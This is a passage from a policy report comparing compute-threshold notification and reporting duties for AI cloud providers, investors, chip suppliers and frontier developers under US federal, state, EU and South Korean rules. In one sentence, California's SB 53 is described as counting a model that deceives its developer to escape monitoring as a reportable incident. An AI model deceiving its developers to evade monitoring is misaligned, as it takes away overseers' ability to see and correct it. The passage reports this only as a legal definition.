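| Who has the duty | US cloud companies and resellers | Operators of large clusters | US investors | Chip suppliers and data centers |
| Whose computing matters | Foreign customers | All customers | Chinese companies | Companies based in China and other restricted countries |
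| The number | Left to later rules | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | 10^23 FLOP for a notice, 10^25 for a ban | Capacity equal to about 760 H100s |
| The duty | Identify customers, report large training runs | Identify customers, keep records | Notify the Treasury or stay out of the deal | Get a licence |
| Position in December 2026 | No final rule | Vetoed | In force since 2 January 2025 | In force since 19 November 2026 |

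### The January 2024 cloud proposal

The Commerce Department proposed two duties for US cloud companies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The first was to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump had ordered this on January 19, 2021, because hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. The second was to report foreign customers who train large models, which came from the 2023 executive order on AI.

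The identity check had no compute threshold and covered every foreign customer who rented computing to run their own software, even on a free trial. The cloud company would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses, along with details of anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. It would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last in use. BIS estimated that between 25 and 1,837 companies would have to comply. The higher figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud services, which BIS thought unlikely.

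The duty to report training runs was narrower. A cloud company would have had 15 days to file a report once it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS left the technical conditions for such a model, including any compute threshold, to later rules. The 2023 order had set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations.

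A report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also have described how the trained model was protected against theft and listed any serious breaches in the previous four years. BIS did not make clear whether it meant the cloud company's security or the customer's. To report the customer's breaches, a cloud company would have had to ask the customer, since it has no other reason to know about them.

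BIS gave examples of who would have to report. A US company that invests in a foreign start-up partly through cloud computing credits must report if it has reason to believe the start-up will use them to train a large enough model. A company that trains a model for a foreign client must report if the model turns out during training to be larger or more capable than planned. If that company keeps its machines in someone else's building, the company must report, not the building's owner. The department's later draft on cluster owners did not settle which of the two must report.

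### What "knowledge" meant, and the cost of a wrong guess

BIS took its definition of knowledge from export controls. Knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and regulators can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Deliberate ignorance would therefore not exempt a cloud company from the duty.

It is less clear what the company had to know. Anyone who rents tens of thousands of advanced chips for three months could train a model above 10^26 operations, whether or not they plan to. BIS's examples all involve a customer with a training plan, which suggests that it did not mean to cover customers who only had the capacity. But a cautious company would have had good reason to report those customers too, because the penalties were heavier for reporting too little than for reporting too much.

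A company that failed to report could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. For a run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $163 million, the maximum would be about $326 million. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. A company that reported an innocent customer in good faith would only have to file a correction within 15 days of learning of the mistake. The section on AI reports gave the customer no way to contest a report.

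A US cloud company would also have had to make its foreign resellers report their own customers' training runs. It would have had to pass those reports to BIS and suspend any reseller that failed to comply. BIS could have exempted a company from the identity check if it had a good programme for preventing abuse, but not from the AI reports.

### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies do not normally read their customers' code or data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the companies can still learn how much computing a customer used and roughly what kind of work it was.

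Billing records put an upper limit on the number of operations a customer could have run. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation. The hardware formula gives a lower figure of about 38,000. Few customers rent even the lower number, so a cloud company can rule out almost all of them.

A cloud company can judge what kind of work a customer is running from measurements it may already collect to maintain its machines, such as power use, chip activity and data traffic between chips. A large pre-training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, moves data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little with the internet, while a model that answers users must constantly exchange data with the outside world. Six cloud companies, large and small, told Heim and colleagues that they often collect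 such information.

Several kinds of innocent customer could still resemble a developer training a reportable model:

- A customer that trains fifty models with 2 × 10^24 operations each uses as much computing as one that trains a single model with 10^26. The bill could be the same in both cases. The cloud company would need network data to see which machines worked together.
- A laboratory that trains a very large weather model may use its chips in much the same way as a language-model developer. What separates them is the training data, which the cloud company cannot see.
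- Film studios and scientists also use AI chips, for graphics and simulations. Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies can probably distinguish this work by its technical characteristics.
- A reseller may rent a huge number of chips through one account and divide them among hundreds of small customers.

Researchers have tested automatic classifiers, but not on separating one huge training run from fifty small ones. In the best-known result that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs an AI workload used, on a public set of more than 3,000 workloads. Researchers in this field mostly generated the workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware, so accuracy could be lower on a commercial cloud.

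Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If a cloud company checked 1,000 large workloads, ten of which exceeded the threshold, with a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, it would correctly flag nine or ten and wrongly flag about 50. Roughly five in six of its reports would then wrongly name a customer. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator.

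They propose that the company first ask customers who want enough chips for a frontier model to declare what they plan to do, then use its measurements to check the declarations and follow up on doubtful cases. Banks treat suspicious transactions in much the same way. This should remove many false alarms, because the customer with fifty models can explain what it is doing, but it works less well against customers who lie.

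A developer could try to hide a training run by using chips in unusual ways, but the wasted computing would be expensive at such a scale. Splitting the run between cloud companies is a more serious problem. A developer training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations could divide the work equally between two companies, and each would see only 7.5 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues reply that next-generation models typically need about ten times more computing than their predecessors, so a developer would need more than ten suppliers to stay below a threshold set just above current models. But a developer whose model is only slightly above the threshold would still need only two. Heim and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies share information with one another and check how fast customers use computing, though sharing information raises privacy and antitrust concerns.

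### The privacy objection

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told BIS that it had "grave concerns" about the proposal's effects on companies and internet users worldwide who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the goal of stopping foreign hackers but thought the proposed measures would not achieve it.

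Foreign customers have particular reason to object, because the records could reach a government that owes them few privacy protections. Heim and colleagues, who support oversight through cloud companies, acknowledge that this distrust is deep. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Customers who don't want to appear in such records can move to a cloud company in another country, and the US government would then know less than before.

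Commercial secrecy is a separate concern. A report that a developer will start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in March and finish in June contains valuable information even if it includes none of the developer's code.

Heim and colleagues reply that oversight can be narrow. It would cover only the few customers who rent enough chips for a frontier model, and would rely on information that cloud companies mostly hold already. The companies could keep this information to themselves unless they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For a customer in an allied country, they could report to that country's government instead of the American one. In future, customers might also use security features built into chips to prove facts about their work, such as which data they trained on, without revealing anything else. These techniques are not yet ready for routine use.

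This answers the objection about large training runs well, but it does not justify the identity check in the 2024 proposal, which would have applied equally to a foreign student with a free trial account. Heim and colleagues leave that broader duty out of their analysis and mention in a footnote that it had drawn criticism over privacy, effectiveness and competitiveness.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also supported the proposal, but wanted to start with the identity check despite its limits. They urged BIS to delay monitoring AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules. Starting with the identity check makes sense if the aim is to catch hackers, who need only a few servers. For frontier models, the narrower approach of Heim and colleagues reaches the relevant customers with far less data.

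BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted, but it relies on a copy from March 2025. When President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the reports on AI training lost their main legal basis. The identity check rested on his own 2021 order, so the Commerce Department would not need the 2023 order to revive it.

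### SB 1047's duty for cluster operators

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed a narrower duty. It would have applied to anyone operating a cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. The operator would have had to act when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", generally one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

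The operator would then have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. It would also have had to log the internet addresses the customer used, keep its records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. The same check would have applied to customers in California and abroad, which is close to Heim and colleagues' proposal to extend identity checks to domestic developers of frontier models.

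Operators had to give their customer records to the attorney general only on request, so this was not a notification duty in the strict sense. That matters a good deal for an innocent heavy user. The fifty-model customer would have had to identify itself and explain its plans, but its name would have stayed with the operator unless the attorney general asked.

The trigger was also easier for operators to apply, because it depended on whether the computing was *sufficient* to train a covered model, which an operator could check in its billing records. But the bill set no period for counting usage, and almost any customer eventually uses enough computing. An operator faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. These amounts are far smaller than twice the value of a cloud contract, so SB 1047 gave operators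 less reason to treat every customer as a suspect. California's later law, SB 53, omits the duty.

### Investors in Chinese AI companies

Of these duties, only the one for investors took effect before November 2026. The Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) carried out an August 2023 order aimed at American money and expertise flowing to sensitive Chinese industries. The rule covers semiconductors and quantum technology as well as AI, and treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

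An American investor must notify the Treasury of a covered deal if the Chinese company develops an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations, according to the National Law Review. The rule bars the deal if the system took more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the developer used mainly biological sequence data. Some deals require notice or are barred regardless of compute, for example if the company designs its system for military use or mass surveillance.

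A run of 10^23 operations costs little enough that a Chinese start-up training even a modest language model of its own is likely to exceed the threshold, so a notice is little evidence that the model is dangerous. The Treasury chose the lowest of the thresholds it had proposed, which is easier to defend as a way of tracking American investment than as a way of finding risky models. The outright ban starts at 10^25 operations, a hundred times higher.

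Under the rule, a Chinese manufacturer that fine-tunes a third party's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use does not become an AI developer by doing so. This exemption does not cover a start-up that sells a product built on a fine-tuned model, so its investors must examine what it did to the model.

Under the Treasury's rule, investors have to classify the deal themselves. Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* contrasts this with the US system for foreign investment coming into the country, in which government agencies review deals. Nixon Peabody (2024), another law firm, adds that investors cannot even get an advisory opinion. An investor who learns after the deal closes of facts that required a notice must still file one.

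The knowledge standard covers what investors should have found out as well as what they knew, so an investor who made no reasonable inquiry cannot plead ignorance of the company's training compute. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations to Take Effect on January 2, 2025* (2024), a company's refusal to give contractual assurances is a warning sign that can help show that the investor knew. A start-up might refuse for ordinary reasons of secrecy, but the investor bears the risk. Investors must also take steps to stop foreign companies they control from making deals that the rule bars Americans from making.

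An investor can sometimes check the compute figure independently. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K2.5 imply about 5.9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training. If Moonshot had trained nothing larger, and none of the rule's other conditions applied, an investment in it would have been notifiable but legal. Later training could add the further 4.1 × 10^24 operations that would bring the model to the limit for a ban. Because estimates of training compute are imprecise, an investor could make one in good faith and still enter a prohibited deal.

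An investor who fails to file a required notice can be fined up to twice the value of the deal, or $10 million on a $5 million investment, because the rule rests on the same emergency-powers law as the cloud proposal. There is no fine for filing an unnecessary notice. But filing one to be safe does not help when a model's training compute is close to 10^25 operations, because a notice does not make a barred deal legal. An investor can then avoid the risk only by staying out of the deal.

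In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defense bill. The Act extends the programme to other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. It also provides for confidential, non-binding feedback to investors, which would ease the problem Nixon Peabody described. The existing thresholds apply until the Treasury replaces them.

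### The November 2026 export rule

As of mid-2025, the US government had no general control on renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS said in May 2025 that a cloud company might need a licence to train models for companies headquartered in China. The compliance-data firm Kharon says this applied only if the cloud company knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026, BIS made customer checks a condition for exporting certain AI chips to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule requires exporters to identify remote cloud customers located in China, Russia and several other countries.

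The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the same chips in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

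A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, with linked data centers counted together. At 40% utilisation, a customer with that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

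Because the threshold is based on computing capacity, a data center generally does not have to work out what its customer is computing, which avoids most of the difficulty of classifying workloads. The burden falls on innocent heavy users. A Chinese film studio that rents 800 H100s in a third country to render graphics would appear to exceed the threshold, as would a drug company running simulations. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes one exception, for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users. Anyone who relies on the exception must report this to BIS.

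The data center must instead find out who its customer is, and sometimes who its customer's customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies in restricted countries. If a German firm rents 800 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the rule could therefore apply to the Norwegian data center and the company that sold it the chips.

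Knowledge is defined as in the 2024 cloud proposal and includes awareness of a high probability. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center has customers in restricted countries. Katten says that if the data center refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. A data center in Europe may have a lawful reason to withhold customer details, such as data-protection law, but it could lose its chip supply by doing so.

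The rule's main duty is to get a licence, which is more demanding than giving notice, but the rule also involves reporting. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt if someone in the transaction reports, which Katten says must happen monthly. Suppliers that don't need a licence must warn their buyers about the threshold. Data centers already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

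BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new authority. A data center operator that challenges the rule in court could quote BIS's earlier advice.

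## Laws that add revenue or other conditions to the compute test

The newer AI safety laws and bills put the notification duty on developers, who know how much computing they used, whereas cloud companies and investors have to find out how much someone else used. Most of these laws and bills keep a compute threshold but add another condition, such as the developer's revenue, its spending on AI or the danger its model poses.

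An extra condition exempts small developers entirely if it is part of the definition of who the law covers. If it only separates large developers from the rest, small developers still have some duties, which may include notification.

### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to frontier developers, those that train models using more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

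| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report when releasing a new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk assessments |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
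| Send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Fine of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The duty to report incidents therefore depends only on compute. It applies to "any frontier model developer", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives the large developers' risk summaries.

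Unlike the EU, California does not require anyone to notify the state when a model passes the threshold. The state learns about a small developer's model when the developer publishes its report on release, or when something goes wrong. A small developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and only uses it internally may never have to file anything.

Few events count as critical safety incidents under the law. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Another is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury, so a small developer whose model was stolen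 might have nothing to report.

Small developers also face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report, because the penalty clause applies only to large ones. The revenue condition therefore exempts small developers from most of the duties and from the main penalty for breaching the rest.

Revenue is easy to check but only roughly indicates which companies can afford the duties. California counts all of a company's revenue, including sales unrelated to AI. A carmaker with $50 billion in revenue would therefore be a large frontier developer from its first model above 10^26 operations, while a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would not be. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose revenue rose from $20 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

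SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

### New York, Illinois and the universities

The lawyer Tam writes in *United States* that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, a year after California's law. The amended act uses California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue condition for large developers. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in its comparison *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that both states use revenue only to identify large developers. Small developers above 10^26 operations are still covered.

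New York's law differs from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Large developers must also register with the New York office and disclose who owns them. Registration gives New York a list of the companies it supervises, which California lacks. But the list leaves out small developers, which the state is least likely to know about already.

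The amendments helped start-ups that depend on investors. The 2025 version's $100 million spending condition would have spared almost no company that trained a frontier model, since a single run of 10^26 operations costs about $163 million at the rental price used earlier. Under the amended act, a start-up can spend that much and face only the lighter duties, as long as its revenue is $500 million or less.

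The 2025 act also exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. California's law has no such exemption. The difference matters little at 10^26 operations, since few universities could spend $163 million on one training run. If one did, California could treat it as a large developer, because many large universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals.

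Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law of this kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam. Audits cost money every year even if nothing goes wrong, so whether the law applies to small developers matters more in Illinois than in the other two states.

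Connecticut's law is narrower. Tam describes it as focused on whistleblower protections and internal channels for reporting risks. Internal reports are not notices to an authority, so the law adds little to the duties discussed here.

### South Korea's risk condition

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its enforcement decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about the system instead of the company. The system must use the most advanced AI technology and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

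A developer whose system meets all of these conditions must identify and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The act does not apply to AI used only for national defence or security.

The Korean conditions exclude harmless models more directly than a revenue condition does. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would probably fall outside the safety duties, even if a giant company had trained it. But a developer has to judge whether a model's risks are serious enough, whereas it can look up its revenue. The EU has a similar difficulty when providers argue that their model is an exception, but they have to send a notice first. In South Korea, a developer that wrongly decides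 its system is not dangerous submits nothing.

Revenue does matter for foreign companies. Under the decree, a foreign company must appoint a representative in South Korea if it has any one of total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service revenue of 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) or an average of a million users a day in the country. The representative's tasks include submitting the safety results.

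### Federal bills, from compute alone to spending

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. One early proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, used the compute threshold alone. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to join a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and parameters on request. They could not have released their systems without complying.

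The penalty would have been at least $1 million a day, so a company with $20 million in annual revenue would have owed a full year's revenue after 20 days. With no second condition, the bill would have imposed the same duties and minimum fine on the smallest covered developer as on the largest.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, so smaller companies would have had no duties under it, whatever models they trained. The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would then probably have lost its duty to report incidents to California and gained no federal duty in its place.

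Representatives Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's core into a bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. They introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations as a frontier developer and sets two higher tiers. Both higher tiers use totals for the past 36 months, recalculated every month.

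- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. Outside organisations licensed by the Commerce Department must also assess how well it controls its risks.

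In the lower tier, the spending figure is much harder to reach than the revenue figure. A company needs average revenue of only about $17 million a year to exceed $50 million in three years, but $1 billion would pay for the computing of about six runs of 10^26 operations. The definition of spending covers security and evaluation as well as training, so spending more on safety brings a developer closer to the heavier duties.

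Incident reports and registrations would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does, including any unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters and any loss of control of the model, even if nobody is hurt.

The Under Secretary would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. The bill requires levels that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and that take into account improvements in algorithms. But such improvements can be a reason to lower the compute threshold, which would take a new act of Congress.

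The July text's definition of an affiliate also omits direct control. It mentions only companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would let a start-up owned directly by a technology giant leave out its parent's revenue and spending. This looks like a drafting error, since the usual legal formula covers both direct and indirect control.

### Who counts as large

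Anthropic published a proposal called the Advanced AI Framework in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

The table shows how these tests apply to four hypothetical companies. All of them train models above every compute threshold discussed here, and their figures have been steady for three years.

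| Company | Large in California and New York? | Large under the July FRONTIER Act? | Covered by Anthropic's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: $20 million revenue, $250 million AI spending a year | No | No | No |
| Laboratory: no sales, $2 billion AI spending a year | No | No | Yes |
| Carmaker: $50 billion revenue, none from AI, $300 million AI spending a year | Yes | No | No |
| AI company: $10 billion revenue, all from AI, $15 billion AI spending a year | Yes | Yes, very large | Yes |

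The hardest case is a laboratory with no sales but enough money to train some of the most powerful models in the world. Only Anthropic's framework covers it, because that framework accepts either spending or revenue, while the FRONTIER Act requires both. The act might still cover such a laboratory unintentionally, since it does not define gross revenue, and the interest on a few billion dollars of investors' money could exceed $50 million in three years.

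The start-up meets none of these tests. Its revenue is too low for the California and New York laws. Its three-year revenue of $60 million is enough for the FRONTIER Act's lower tier, but its spending of $750 million is not.

### Sacks's objection to Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 the press reported that Anthropic had shown a draft bill, known as AEGIS, to a few congressional offices. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to its compute threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post of 17 October, in which he wrote that some ideas in the bill could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

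Sacks returned to the point on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the 10^27 associated with leading models.

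Sacks is partly right about a test based on compute alone. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $16 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, while a run of 10^27 costs about $1.6 billion. Cursor's Composer models probably passed 10^25, though they are much smaller than the leading models. If computing gets cheaper, more small companies will pass that threshold. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most software companies build on other developers' models and never train one of this size.

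If the draft keeps the revenue and spending tests from the June framework, a start-up that trains a model above 10^25 operations would be exempt until it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Renting H100s for $1 billion would provide about 6 × 10^26 operations, enough for sixty training runs of 10^25. Keeping the tests would address most of Sacks's objection, since it would limit the rules to something close to his "true frontier companies".

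The evidence that the draft keeps these tests is good but indirect. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, criticised the draft for closely matching the June framework, according to reactions collected by the blogger Zvi. But Bores and others also found it weaker than the framework in places, so the two texts aren't identical. Baker Botts attributes the revenue and spending tests to the framework but does not say that they are in the bill. None of these accounts quotes the draft's definition of a covered developer, which would settle the question.

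Anthropic's most detailed reply came from Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi quotes Cimino calling the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language and agreeing that it could be improved. Cimino first answered two other criticisms, that the bill would override too much state law and that it would make dangerous models too hard to block. Neither answer deals with the 10^25 threshold, so Anthropic's case against Sacks has to rest on the framework's conditions.

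If the size tests are in the bill, a low compute threshold still brings in more models from the same companies. A developer with $10 billion in AI revenue would have to follow the rules for a medium-sized model of 2 × 10^25 operations, as well as for its largest ones. That may be reasonable, since a big developer already has the staff to test its models, and objecting to it is different from Sacks's complaint about start-ups.

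The conditions could also leave a gap in reporting if the draft overrides state law. Baker Botts says the draft would displace some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it displaced them for every developer but imposed federal duties only on large ones, a small developer above 10^26 operations would no longer have to report incidents to anyone. Start-ups might welcome this, but states would lose their only warning about developers too small for federal supervision. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the language on state law, though he mentioned different areas, including standards for independent evaluators.

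### The bills on the table in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the newsletter Transformer, describes three serious frontier AI bills before Congress by early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer could owe federal and state notices for the same incident.

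*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, says the three representatives' SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from "frontier labs". It gives no figure for compute, revenue or spending, and neither do Hashim and colleagues, for this bill or the other two. The July figures are therefore the best available guide to FRONTIER, but only to that bill, and Trahan may have changed them.

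The trigger matters more in these bills than in California's law because the duties are heavier. According to a release carried by Targeted News Service, the MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December, targets "the most advanced" and most dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues write that it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. With a threshold of 10^25 operations and no size condition, a start-up could spend $16 million on a model and then have to wait for approval to release it. A threshold of 10^26 with a $1 billion spending condition would cover very few companies.

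The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how many resources go into developing them. Those resources include computing power, so the government could cap training compute as well as track it. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

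The White House has relied on voluntary commitments and has not set a threshold in law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Voluntary commitments avoid arguments about where to set a threshold, but they reach only the companies that sign them.

### A start-up with $20 million in revenue

Suppose a start-up has earned $20 million a year for three years and pays for its training with investors' money. Training a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations costs it about $20 million, and training one with 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs about $196 million. The table shows what duties it would have if it offered either model in all of these places.

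| Law or proposal | 1.2 × 10^25 operations | 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks | Notice within two weeks |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York, from January 2027 | Nothing | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| South Korea | No safety results | Safety results, if the model meets the risk conditions |
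| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nothing | Full evaluation before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Nothing | No safety framework or annual audit |
| Anthropic's draft, if compute is the only test | All duties | All duties |
| Anthropic's draft, with the June framework's tests | Nothing | Nothing |

The start-up must give notice of the smaller model only in the EU, whose threshold has no revenue condition. None of the enacted US state laws with a 10^26 threshold applies. Sacks's concern about small developers at 10^25 operations therefore fits existing EU law better than any American statute.

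For the larger model, California and New York require the start-up to file reports only if an incident occurs. California also requires it to publish a basic report when it releases the model there. Its duties in Illinois depend on whether SB 315, like California's law, keeps some duties for developers below the large tier. In South Korea, it may need a local representative despite its small size if the decree counts sales outside the country, because AI service revenue of about $7 million is enough to trigger that requirement.

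The start-up's duties can grow without further training. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2027, it would become a large developer in California and New York in January 2028, and would owe risk summaries, a safety framework and a New York registration for the model it already had. The same could happen sooner if a company with $600 million in revenue bought control of it, since both states count the revenue of affiliates. Under the July FRONTIER Act, that revenue would add duties only if the start-up also spent $1 billion on AI development within three years. It would then have 90 days to publish its framework, or until a year after the act became law if that was later.

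## How many developers are caught, and whether compute tracks danger

Sacks warned that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The best public numbers to compare this with come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates the training compute of thousands of models.

### Thirty-three models from twelve developers

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, from twelve developers, that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. To find them, its researchers went through recent releases from companies with enough hardware for such a run, searched leaderboards for models that scored as well as ones known to be above 10^25, and checked the most-downloaded large models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They could not rule out that another 22 models also reached the threshold.

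| Developer | Models listed | Largest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
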